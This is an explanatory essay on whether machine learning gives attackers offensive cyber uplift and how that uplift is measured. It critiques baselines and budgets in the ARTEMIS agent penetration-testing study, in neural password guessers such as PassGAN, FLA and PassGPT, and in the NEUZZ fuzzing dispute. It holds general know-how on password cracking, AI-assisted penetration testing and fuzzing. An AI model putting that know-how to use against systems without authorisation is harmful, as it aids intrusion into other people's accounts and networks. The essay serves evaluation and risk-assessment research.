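# Has machine learning increased offensive cyber capability, and how can its future effect be forecast?

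## What uplift means and how it is measured

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems, steal from them or disrupt them. Attackers had plenty of this ability before machine learning, so showing that an AI system can carry out part of an attack does not settle whether AI has made attackers more capable. AI makes an attacker more capable if it lets them do something that the same attacker could not do, or could not do as cheaply, without it. This difference is usually called *uplift*.

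A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do what the owner did not intend. An *exploit* is a program or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. *Machine learning* means fitting a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A *language model* is a machine-learning system that learns to predict text. It reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are units about the length of a short word. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps towards a goal.

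A cyberattack usually takes several steps. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model with seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing the attack code), delivery (getting the code to the target), exploitation (triggering a flaw in the target), installation (setting up lasting access), command and control (controlling the compromised machine remotely) and actions on objectives (carrying out the theft or sabotage). AI may help a great deal with one stage and hardly at all with another.

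In its simplest form uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = outcome with AI − outcome without AI

The outcome can be anything an attacker cares about, such as the share of targets breached. The figure without AI comes from a *baseline*, the tool, person or method that a researcher compares with the AI system. The *budget* is what each side may use, whether guesses, time, computing power, tokens or money.

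Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) found that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) means help for bad actors with harmful tasks, and that OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the change from one model version to the next. The paper adds that "uplift" implies improvement, while a measured effect can be zero or negative. The subtraction above can give either result.

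Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to measure uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. The choice matters when the baseline is low, because a small difference can then be a large ratio. A rise from 1% to 5% is 4 percentage points but a fivefold increase, while a rise from 40% to 60% is 20 points but only a 1.5-fold increase. When the baseline is zero the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, though, the baseline can easily be zero by chance. If ten people all fail a task without AI, the true success rate of people like them could still be as high as about 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

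"Without AI" is ambiguous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses as its baseline an attacker who makes negligible use of AI, which suits the question of how much AI as a whole has added. For a decision about whether to release a new model, the baseline should include the models attackers can already get, because a new model can add very little to last year's even when AI as a whole adds a lot.

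### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest way to measure uplift is to run a machine-learning tool and a conventional one on the same task and count each one's successes. For example, a test might compare how many passwords a neural network and an established program guess correctly. Such tests take little effort to run and repeat, and they isolate the method's contribution if conditions are equal. They don't involve attackers, so they can't show whether anyone would adopt the tool or whether difficulty with the task was limiting attackers.

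Two test formats recur here. A *capture-the-flag challenge* (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which researchers can safely test a multi-step attack. A model's score on either measures its capability, but it measures uplift only when compared with the score of someone or something else on the same tasks.

Comparing people who have AI with people who don't comes closest to the definition of uplift, because the two groups differ only in their access. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI system alone, because otherwise a researcher cannot tell whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. Controlled trials are slow, and for ethical reasons they can use only harmless stand-ins for the real task. They are also scarce in cybersecurity, which accounts for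 one of the nine results on harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate.

The remaining design compares autonomous agents with human experts. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten penetration testers and several agents access to a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission and report the vulnerabilities they find. The team ran two versions of its own agent system, ARTEMIS, on models from 2025. The better version found nine valid vulnerabilities and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten humans.

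ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first 10 because the humans had about 10. This matched the hours but not the labour, since ARTEMIS had as many as eight sub-agents working at once. The abstract contrasts $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version beat only half of the humans, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional.

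A contest like this shows whether an agent can stand in for an expert, and at what price. Such a substitute is valuable to an attacker who could never have hired the expert. The contest does not show how much an expert would gain from using the agent, because the study had no group of professionals working with ARTEMIS. The attackers also faced a weaker defence than normal, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked.

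### One result, several uplifts

Measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a machine-learning tool breaks into 40 of 100 test machines and a conventional tool with its default settings breaks into 25, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If an expert configures the conventional tool for these machines and it breaks into 38, the uplift from the same machine-learning tool falls to 2 points.

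Either figure could be right, depending on the attacker's skill. An attacker with no expertise would have used the default settings and so gains 15 points, provided that the learned tool needs no expertise either, which its inventors are badly placed to judge. A skilled group gains 2. Only the comparison with the 38 can support the claim that machine learning achieves something conventional methods do not. That score is the closest in the example to a *strong baseline*, meaning the best available conventional alternative, run competently and with equal resources.

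A fair comparison also requires equal resources, and the figure of 38 may not meet that condition. Suppose the learned tool had four hours of computing time for each machine, while the conventional tool had one. With four hours, the expert's version might reach 44, which would make the uplift negative. The imbalance can also favor the conventional tool. Perhaps the expert spent three days configuring it and would have reached only 33 with a single day.

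| Conventional tool | Machines breached, of 100 | Uplift of the learned tool (40 of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, one hour per machine | 25 | +15 |
| Expert, three days of set-up, one hour per machine | 38 | +2 |
| Expert, three days of set-up, four hours per machine | 44 | −4 |
| Expert, one day of set-up, four hours per machine | 33 | +7 |

The number of attempts is also part of the budget. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by the US National Academies, stresses that the output of generative AI is probabilistic. An agent that succeeds on one try in ten will succeed at least once in twenty independent tries about 88% of the time. It would be misleading to compare that 88% with a human's success rate on a single attempt, because the agent had twenty.

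Chance can also produce a gap between two such success rates. If each tool faced its own random sample of 100 machines, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. An uplift of 2 points could then easily be due to chance. An uplift of 15 points has a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in fifty if the tools were equally good. Researchers disagree about whether that is strong enough evidence. For new causal claims from trials of AI, Gipiškis and colleagues ask for a p-value below 0.005, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the customary 0.05 and worry more about false negatives, since overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. The 15-point uplift meets only the looser standard. That standard seems the better fit for a decision about safeguards,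 while the stricter one suits a general claim that AI has changed what attackers can do.

### Success, speed, cost and the number of attackers

So far the outcome measured has been a success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish *capability uplift*, which raises skill and lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from *throughput uplift*, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Murray and colleagues separate the chance that an attack succeeds from the number of attacks and from the size and defences of the victims within reach. An even finer division is useful because success, speed, cost and the number of capable attackers can each change without the others.

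If two tools each breach 38 of 100 machines, the uplift in success rate is zero, even if one takes a week per machine and the other an hour. But if defenders need three days to install a fix, only the faster tool can breach a machine in time. A faster attack is not always cheaper, since a hundred agents working in parallel finish sooner than one but may cost no less. Money is also only part of what an attack takes. For each stage, Rodriguez and colleagues count time, human effort, the knowledge required and the difficulty of repeating the attack on a larger scale.

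The number of capable attackers is the easiest of the four to miss. If a tool raised novices from 0 successes in 100 to 20 and left experts at 60, a trial on experts would find no uplift, even though the number of people able to carry out the attack might have grown many times over. Nadya Bliss, a co-author of the National Academies' consultation, refers to this change when she recalls, in Arizona State University's *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), that a sophisticated attack used to require a sophisticated attacker.

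### Why a better test score is not yet more harm

Lin and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-5, on both a standard benchmark and the university's live network. On Cybench, a collection of CTFs, it solved 48.6% of the challenges inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside a simpler agent program, CyAgent, a difference they attributed to chance. On the network, it earned 53.2 points inside ARTEMIS and 19.4 inside CyAgent. Judged by the CTF scores alone, the two systems would have seemed equal. ARTEMIS was better at planning and at working for hours, which short puzzles barely test.

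A test can also measure steps that were never the obstacle, and a perfect score on those can help an attacker less than a middling score on the hardest step. Suppose an attack has three steps, with 50%, 50% and 4% chances of success, so the whole attack works 1% of the time. If AI makes the two easier steps certain to succeed, the attack works 4% of the time. If AI instead raises only the hardest step to 50%, the attack works 12.5% of the time.

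Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, may be a real case of a capability arriving without an immediate rise in the harm people expected from it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that language models could write persuasive phishing emails by late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. A non-profit that tracks such attacks recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers, though they allow that adoption may have been slow. These figures predate today's agents, so they cannot settle what has happened since.

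In the models that Murray and colleagues build, harm depends on how many people attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Capability tests bear most directly on the success rate. Harm also depends on how defenders respond, which is the hardest part to measure. The National Academies report that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive tasks, or for tracking how those abilities change. According to their consultation, AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term, because finding flaws and writing exploits can be sped up more easily than coordinating a defence across an organisation. This argument is plausible, but it is based on how the two kinds of work are organised rather than on measured uplift.

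Even with better tests, someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

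## Choosing a strong baseline for neural password guessing

Password guessing clearly shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. Neural password guessers have existed since 2016, the conventional tools are free and mature, and anyone can count how many passwords a tool guesses correctly.

A well-run website stores only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the password and impractical to reverse. Someone who steals the hashes can still guess a password, hash the guess and check for a match. Researchers imitate this attack with passwords from old leaks. They give a tool part of a leaked list to learn from, let it make a set number of guesses, and report what share of the remaining passwords it guessed. They often use a list from RockYou, a gaming company that lost more than 32 million passwords in 2009.

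### How the tools produce guesses

Hashcat and John the Ripper, the two best-known conventional tools, start from a list of dictionary words and leaked passwords. They apply hand-written rules to every entry, such as adding a digit or replacing "a" with "@". They don't estimate how likely each guess is, so the order of guesses depends on how someone arranged the words and rules.

A *Markov model* builds a password one character at a time. It counts how often each character follows the few characters before it in leaked passwords, and favours the most likely strings. After "123", for instance, the next character is probably "4".

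A *probabilistic grammar* learns templates and the strings that fill them. From "monkey99" it learns the template of six letters followed by two digits, and it adds "monkey" to its six-letter strings and "99" to its two-digit strings. The probability of a guess is the probability of its template times the probability of each part. If 5% of passwords fit this template, 0.2% of six-letter strings are "dragon" and 3% of two-digit strings are "99", then "dragon99" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.03, or three in a million, even if nobody in the leak used it.

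*Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) replaced the counting with a neural network, now known as FLA. Like a Markov model, FLA predicts the next character, but it looks at the previous ten characters, while the best Markov models typically look at five. It can also give sensible probabilities to combinations it has never seen. To produce guesses, it lists every string whose probability exceeds a threshold and sorts them from most to least likely.

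PassGAN, from 2017, is a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One turns random numbers into strings, and the other classifies strings as generated or real passwords. PassGPT, from 2023, uses the architecture of the language model GPT-2 but is trained only on passwords. Both generate guesses by sampling at random from what they have learned, so guesses repeat. In an early test of PassGAN, only 529 million of 10 billion guesses were different from one another.

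Markov models and grammars are also fitted to data, so strictly speaking they are machine learning too. Here, uplift means how much neural methods improve on older statistical methods and hand-written rules.

### The PassGAN claim

The best-known claim for neural guessing is probably from *PassGAN* (Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues, 2017), which reported that PassGAN and Hashcat together matched 51% to 73% more passwords than Hashcat alone. That margin is the gain from adding PassGAN's guesses to Hashcat's, not PassGAN's lead over Hashcat. The combination also made roughly twenty times as many guesses as the baseline. Hashcat, with a public rule set called Best64, made about 0.36 billion different guesses, and PassGAN added about 7 billion.

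When each tool had about 0.36 billion guesses, PassGAN matched 15.1% of the RockYou test passwords that were not in the training data. Hashcat matched 31.8%, about twice as many.

The 51% to 73% gain comes from a later revision, which became a conference paper in 2019. In the first version, from 2017, the gain was 18% to 24%, with only about half a billion PassGAN guesses added to Hashcat's. PassGAN itself hardly improved between the two versions, since it already matched 14.5% with 441 million distinct guesses in the first. Nearly all of the increase in the gain therefore came from the extra guesses.

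The first version's figures imply that, on RockYou, Hashcat matched one new password for every 700 guesses, and PassGAN's additional guesses matched one for every 4,400. This does not prove that PassGAN's guesses were poor, because guesses become less productive once the easy passwords have been matched. A comparison with another half-billion conventional guesses would settle the question, but Hitaj and colleagues did not report one. They tested a second Hashcat rule set, which made 646 million different guesses by itself, but did not report how many passwords the two rule sets matched together.

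They allowed the imbalance because a rule-based tool runs out of guesses once it has applied every rule to every word, whereas PassGAN can continue almost indefinitely. But that limit applies only to one word list with one rule set. Someone with time for 7 billion more guesses could load more rules or switch to a Markov model, which both conventional tools offer. In September 2017, a contributor to John the Ripper's mailing list wrote that PassGAN and FLA both guess much like the Markov-style modes the tool already had (Openwall, 2017). This describes FLA better than PassGAN, which produces the whole string at once. The comparison shows only that PassGAN finds some passwords that Best64 misses. It remains unclear whether other conventional methods would have found them too.

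The first version also reported that PassGAN matched about twice as many passwords as John the Ripper when each had 529 million guesses. However, John the Ripper had generated about 60 billion guesses, and Hitaj and colleagues drew its 529 million from these at random. No competent attacker would discard 99% of the guesses at random, so this baseline was weak even though the budgets were equal.

Other features of the tests favoured the conventional tools. Experts had spent years refining the Hashcat rules on leaks that included RockYou and LinkedIn, the two sources of test passwords. The LinkedIn passwords had leaked as hashes, so the test could include only those that someone had already cracked, probably with tools like Hashcat. PassGAN may therefore be somewhat better than these scores suggest.

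Press coverage mostly paid little attention to the baseline. Dark Reading's *PassGAN* reported that PassGAN had matched nearly 47% of the RockYou test passwords and was at least competitive with Hashcat's best rules. That 47% includes repeated passwords and passwords that were also in the training data. By the same count, Hashcat matched 76.8%. The article also said that 47% of PassGAN's guesses would have worked, but fewer than 0.2% of its distinct guesses matched any password. Slashdot's *AI Just Made Guessing Your Password a Whole Lot Easier* reported that PassGAN, combined with existing tools, had guessed more than a quarter of 43 million LinkedIn passwords. The combination guessed 27.0%, but Hashcat alone had guessed 22.9%.

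PassGAN returned to the news in 2023 with a different 51% figure. TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Instantly Crack Simple Passwords With AI* reported that Home Security Heroes, a website that reviews security products, ran PassGAN on 15.6 million passwords and concluded that it could crack 51% of common passwords within a minute. PassGAN cracked passwords of four to seven characters instantly or within minutes, and longer ones were harder to crack. According to IBTimes UK's *PassGAN AI can crack passwords in seconds, should we panic?*, the Ars Technica editor Dan Goodin called PassGAN "mostly hype", and Jeremi Gosney, a senior principal engineer at Yahoo, said that conventional tools could achieve similar results.

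The critics were right that the claim lacked a baseline. For short passwords, trying every possible string is a good enough baseline. There are about 70 trillion possible strings of seven keyboard characters. *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) reports that attackers could already make 100 trillion guesses within hours against fast hash functions. A program with no information about how people choose passwords could therefore try every seven-character password in hours and every six-character one in minutes. Readers also need to know the hash function and hardware to interpret a cracking time.

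### Professional crackers as a baseline

Ur and colleagues tested whether the automated tools in academic studies guess passwords as well as real attackers do. They hired a firm that specialises in password recovery and gave it passwords from a set of 13,345. They ran Hashcat, John the Ripper, a grammar and a Markov model on the same passwords. The passwords came from volunteers in earlier studies rather than from a leak, because the professionals would already have known most passwords in any major leak.

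The professionals beat every automated method, though often only after billions or trillions of guesses. Their advantage came partly from experience. They wrote new rules based on what they had already cracked, while the automated methods ran without supervision. They also had private word lists, so the comparison does not separate the effect of skill from that of data. This matters little for threat assessment, because a skilled attacker has both skill and data.

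Ur and colleagues also found that the four automated methods together come close to the professionals' results, if a password counts as guessed once any one method has guessed it. The combination is therefore a cheap substitute for hiring professionals. It does get more guesses, four billion in total if each method makes a billion, but at this stage even a tenfold increase usually adds only a modest share of passwords.

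All of this depended on careful configuration. With the default settings that many researchers used, the tools made passwords look safer than they were. Better settings also changed the ranking of the methods. Earlier studies had put Markov models well ahead of grammars, and grammars well ahead of John the Ripper. Ur and colleagues found that the Markov model led slightly at first, but the grammar later overtook it on ordinary passwords. The best configurations of Hashcat and John the Ripper often did about as well as either, and sometimes better. Much of the apparent advantage of statistical methods therefore came from weak baselines.

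Members of the same group developed FLA a year later and compared it with all four of these methods, in configurations that earlier work had found effective. This makes their study better evidence for neural guessing than the PassGAN paper. FLA matched or beat the best other method at smaller numbers of guesses and was clearly ahead from about 10 billion. After a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) guesses, it had guessed 70% of passwords that had to mix upper case, lower case, digits and symbols, compared with 57% for the next best method. The one exception was on passwords from the web host 000webhost, where FLA did worse than other methods with a larger and apparently less suitable set of training data.

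A combination of all the methods still did better than FLA alone. But the combination included FLA, so this result cannot show how much FLA added to the other four methods. A skilled attacker already has the conventional methods and will keep using them, so the uplift for that attacker is the difference between the best combination with a neural model and the best combination without one, at the same total budget.

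### Six neural models on the same data

For years, researchers tested each new neural model on different passwords and under different conditions. *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari et al., 2025) rebuilt six of the models and tested them all the same way, on eight leaked datasets with up to 500 million guesses. The scores below are for passwords of at most 12 characters and 500 million guesses.

| Model | Year | Design | RockYou passwords guessed | Average over the eight datasets |
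|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLA | 2016 | Recurrent network, one character at a time | 60.5% | 49.2% |
| PassGAN | 2017 | Generative adversarial network | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| PLR-GAN | 2021 | Improved version of PassGAN | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| PassFlow | 2022 | Flow-based network | 18.5% | 12.8% |
| VGPT2 | 2022 | Autoencoder with parts of GPT-2 | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| PassGPT | 2023 | GPT-2 architecture, one character at a time | 48.9% | 37.2% |

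FLA, the oldest model, easily performed best, matching three times as many RockYou passwords as PLR-GAN. PLR-GAN matched 59% more than PassGAN, so a paper that compared only those two would appear to show good progress. The two models that did well both build a password character by character.

The comparison may slightly disadvantage PassGAN and PassGPT, which sample guesses at random. Only 55% of PassGAN's guesses and 73% of PassGPT's were unique, while FLA never repeats a guess. If repeats counted towards the 500 million, as seems likely, both models made fewer distinct guesses than FLA. This would make little difference to PassGAN, which gained under two percentage points when its guesses doubled from 250 to 500 million. It could matter more for PassGPT, whose results are close to FLA's.

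Corrias and colleagues also ran Hashcat, John the Ripper, a grammar and a Markov model. Hashcat beat every neural model except FLA on the two smallest datasets, from the dating site Ashley Madison and the Italian mail provider Libero, but fell behind on the larger ones. Corrias and colleagues conclude that the best neural models outperform conventional tools, which have probably reached their limit.

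Hashcat's decline on large datasets results at least partly from how it was tested. Corrias and colleagues kept only its first 500 million guesses, and Hashcat applies all of its rules to one word before it moves on to the next. With a hypothetical 1,000 rules, 500 million guesses would cover 500,000 words. That is enough for the whole Ashley Madison training list, which has about 300,000 entries, but for little more than 1% of the LinkedIn list, which has about 40 million. An expert with that limit would have chosen fewer rules and more words. Corrias and colleagues recognise that this ordering concentrates Hashcat's guesses in a small part of the possible passwords, but they did not rerun the test with a better allocation. For John the Ripper, they sampled guesses at random, as Hitaj and colleagues had done.

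The way they divided the data probably hurt the rule-based tools further. They set aside a random fifth of each dataset for testing, then deleted from the training data every password that also appeared in the test set. A password that 20 people share has a 99% chance of appearing in the test set at least once, so the training data lost almost all of the most common passwords. This hurts every method, but probably rule-based tools most, because they can only modify the words on their lists. A real attacker's list would certainly include common passwords such as "123456". The LinkedIn and Ashley Madison lists do not have this problem because almost every password in them appears only once.

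Taking only Hashcat's first guesses was therefore unfair to it on the large datasets, and its scores there are weak evidence of what it can do. The grammar is a better baseline because it makes its most likely guesses first, so it loses much less when the list is cut short. On the two hardest datasets, LinkedIn and 000webhost, it finished only a few percentage points behind FLA. On the others, it nearly kept pace at first and then fell further behind. The Markov model might also have done better if Corrias and colleagues had used the version that Melicher and colleagues found to work best, which looks at more characters. FLA's advantage over older methods looks real, but it is small on the hardest datasets, and nobody knows how FLA would compare with a Hashcat expert given the same number of guesses.

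### Equal guesses or equal time

All of these studies compare tools by the number of guesses. Whether that is the right budget depends on what limits the attacker. If generating and checking run side by side, the number of guesses that an attacker can make in a given time is

guesses = time × min(*g*, *c*)

where *g* is the number of guesses that the tool can generate per second and *c* is the number that the attacker can check per second. When checking is slower than generating for both tools, they make the same number of guesses in the same time, and it doesn't matter which budget a researcher equalises. Some hash functions, such as bcrypt, are slow by design and put attackers in this position. Equal guesses is also the right budget for attacks on a live login page that locks the account after a few mistakes.

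With a fast hash function, a slower generator tests fewer guesses in the same time. Suppose a neural model produces 10,000 guesses per second, a rule-based tool produces 10 million, and both run for 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If a slow hash function limits the attacker to checking 1,000 guesses per second, both test 100 million guesses. With a hash function fast enough that checking is never the bottleneck, the neural model tests 1 billion guesses and the rule-based tool tests 1 trillion.

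| Budget | Neural model | Rule-based tool | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion guesses each | 52% | 42% | +10 points |
| 28 hours, slow hash function | 45% (100 million guesses) | 35% (100 million guesses) | +10 points |
| 28 hours, fast hash function | 52% (1 billion guesses) | 65% (1 trillion guesses) | −13 points |

The neural model makes better guesses throughout, but it still cracks fewer passwords when the rule-based tool can make a thousand times as many guesses. If the neural model also needs the graphics cards that check the guesses, it falls further behind. But an attacker can generate a list once, store it and use it on many leaks, which spreads the computation across them.

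Published speeds suggest that the problem is real. Melicher and colleagues estimated that listing 10 billion guesses with FLA would take about 16 days on one graphics card, or roughly 7,000 guesses per second. Making the 100 trillion guesses that Ur and colleagues mention in ten hours would require almost 3 billion per second. At FLA's speed, the quadrillion guesses that gave it a 13-point lead would take more than 4,000 years on that card. Melicher and colleagues avoided the wait by estimating statistically how many guesses each password would need. Their code was not optimised, the card is now old, and an attacker could use many cards, so the gap must be smaller today. But it is large enough that FLA's lead at a quadrillion guesses is weak evidence of what an attacker could have done with it in 2016.

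Comparing methods at equal numbers of guesses did suit their main purpose, which was to build a meter that warns people about weak passwords, because a meter should not assume that attackers' software will always be slow. An attacker could make MAYA's maximum of 500 million guesses in a fraction of a second against a fast hash function at the 2015 speed, but would need almost six days at 1,000 checks per second. MAYA's results are therefore most informative about slow hash functions, for which it is right to compare methods at equal numbers of guesses anyway.

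### Language models

The newest guessers adapt general language models to passwords. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) describes PassLLM, which consists of existing models tuned on password data, and tests it on 11 real datasets. In untargeted guessing, where the attacker wants as many passwords as possible from a large list, PassLLM's success rate was generally 2.87% to 17.07% higher than the best rival's. These gains are probably relative. If so, PassLLM would guess about 31% to 35% of passwords where the best rival guessed 30%.

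The gains were larger when the attacker knew something about the victim. With personal details such as a name or birthday, PassLLM guessed 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 guesses, an improvement of 15.10% to 45.98% over the best rival. When the attacker knew another of the victim's passwords but no personal details, the improvement was 6.31% to 13.87%. The slowness of language models matters least here, because an attacker who gets only 100 tries per person needs good guesses far more than fast ones. Speed matters more in untargeted guessing, and Zou and colleagues made generation 11.5 times faster by training a smaller model to imitate the large one, with little loss of success. In the invented example above, a speed-up of that size would still leave the neural model with about a ninetieth of the rule-based tool's guesses.

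Language models without such tuning can do very badly. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave three of them details about a user and asked for ten likely passwords. Each model guessed correctly for fewer than 1.5% of users, while five conventional methods scored between 17% and 31%. This is weak evidence about language models in general. The largest of the three had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a comparison with a weak AI system can mislead as easily as one with a weak baseline. The 20,000 users and their passwords were also synthetic, so a rule-based method may have done well because its rules resembled those of the program that generated the data. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, with the rule-based method at 21.9% in a table and 33.07% in the text.

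*PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) took a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on RockYou passwords. The original PassGPT had the same kind of architecture but was trained from scratch. The table gives the share of RockYou test passwords that each tool matched.

| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
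| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Hashcat outperformed PassGPT+ at 100,000 guesses and the original PassGPT at up to 10 million. The headline result, a 16% relative improvement over PassGPT, is at 100 million guesses, where Hashcat has no score. Anand and colleagues took the figures for PassGPT and some other rivals from earlier papers, so the models were probably not all tested on the same passwords. They ran each test only once. They also made their model larger than PassGPT and trained it for longer, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the gain came from GPT-2's knowledge of language.

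Their comparison includes neither FLA nor a grammar, although both had done well in MAYA a year earlier. In MAYA, FLA, a 2016 model, scored 60.5% on RockYou, almost 12 percentage points more than PassGPT. The advantage of PassGPT+ over PassGPT shrank from 56% at a million guesses to 33% at 10 million and 16% at 100 million. Raising PassGPT's MAYA score by 16% would bring it to about 57%, still below FLA's. Even 57% may be too high an estimate for PassGPT+, because MAYA allowed 500 million guesses and the advantage may shrink further by then.

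## Checking how the comparison was run in neural fuzzing

The main problem with the password guesser comparisons was the choice of baseline. A comparison with a good baseline can still go wrong if the test contains bugs or the tools run under different conditions. Both problems arise in a dispute over NEUZZ, a neural tool for finding software bugs.

### How fuzzing works

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and other faults. Some of the bugs it reveals are vulnerabilities, so both attackers and defenders fuzz. Purely random inputs rarely reach much of a program's code. A PDF reader, for example, rejects random bytes almost at once.

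A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, usually by counting *edges*, which are jumps from one block of code to another. The fuzzer starts with some sample inputs, changes a few bytes at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches a new edge, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it again later. Over millions of rounds, the inputs reach deeper into the program. The best-known fuzzers of this kind are AFL and its successor, AFL++.

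Random changes to an input work badly when a program requires exact values. If some code runs only when four particular bytes are all correct, a random guess at those bytes has a 1 in 256<sup>4</sup> (about 4.3 billion) chance of being right. A fuzzer that could locate those bytes and test each one separately would need at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

### What NEUZZ does and what its inventors claimed

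She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, tried to find the important bytes with a neural network. They ran AFL on a program for an hour, which produced about 2,000 inputs on average, and trained the network to predict which edges each input reaches. A real program switches abruptly from one branch to another, so most small changes to a byte have no effect and a few have a large one. The network approximates this behaviour with a smooth function, which has a slope that NEUZZ can calculate:

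slope = ∂*f<sub>i</sub>* / ∂*x<sub>j</sub>*

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether the input reaches edge *i*, and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the value of byte *j*. A steep slope in either direction suggests that byte *j* affects whether the input reaches edge *i*. NEUZZ concentrates its changes on the bytes with the steepest slopes and retrains the network as it discovers new edges.

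The network cannot learn how to reach code that no input has reached. *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the network identifies the input bytes that affect a branch the program has already taken. Changing those bytes may send the program down the other branch.

Dongdong She and colleagues reported that NEUZZ reached three times as many edges as rival fuzzers in 24 hours on ten real programs, and found 31 previously unknown bugs that the others missed. Their figures for the ten programs total 24,317 new edges for NEUZZ and 9,123 for AFL, a ratio of 2.7.

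These counts exclude the edges that AFL reached in the first hour, before the comparison began. With those 46,022 edges included, NEUZZ's total is about 1.3 times AFL's. New edges are a reasonable measure because every fuzzer started from the same inputs, but "3X more edge coverage" does not mean that NEUZZ covered three times as much of the program.

The test favoured NEUZZ in part because Dongdong She and colleagues chose its settings by trying them on four of the ten test programs. NEUZZ found 4.7 times as many new edges as AFL on those four programs, and 2.2 times as many on the other six. The programs differ in other ways, so tuning may not explain the gap. But *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists tuning on test data among ten common pitfalls, because it makes a method look better than it will be on new data.

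In a separate test on 50 deliberately vulnerable programs, NEUZZ found bugs in 31 and AFL in 21. But She and colleagues modified the programs that NEUZZ ran so it could solve exact-value checks one byte at a time. They don't describe doing the same for AFL, so some of NEUZZ's lead may have come from the modification rather than the neural network.

### Two re-tests by other researchers

Wu and colleagues ran NEUZZ and AFL on 28 programs, five times each. They used nine of the ten programs from the NEUZZ paper and added 19 that other fuzzing researchers often use. NEUZZ reached 10.5% more new edges than AFL on average. When they counted edges as the NEUZZ paper had, the lead was 35.3%, so the counting method alone more than tripled it. That is still far below the lead of about 170% in the NEUZZ paper.

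The choice of programs mattered even more. By the first method of counting, NEUZZ beat AFL on all nine of the original programs and found 67% more new edges in total. On the 19 added programs, it beat AFL on ten, lost on nine and found 8% fewer new edges in total. That deficit comes from one program, libsass, on which both fuzzers found several times as many edges as on any other. Without libsass, the two fuzzers found about the same number.

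Wu and colleagues also tested whether the network was choosing useful bytes. They built a version of NEUZZ that focused on the bytes with the smallest slopes, which the network rated least important. Normal NEUZZ found 8.1% more edges than this reversed version, so the network had learned something. The figure probably overstates the network's value, since deliberately choosing the lowest-rated bytes should do worse than choosing at random. On the nine original programs, the reversed version still found 51% more edges than AFL, compared with 67% for normal NEUZZ. About three quarters of the lead on those programs therefore did not depend on the network picking the right bytes. It may have come from trying every possible value of a byte, which needs no learning and which She and colleagues credit for many of the bugs they found.

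Neither study included AFL++, which its developers first described in a 2020 paper. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) compared it with several other fuzzers on 23 programs, running each fuzzer on each program 30 times for 24 hours. The whole study took more than 11 years of processor time. AFL++ came first on ten programs, and NEUZZ did worse than the older AFL on 20.

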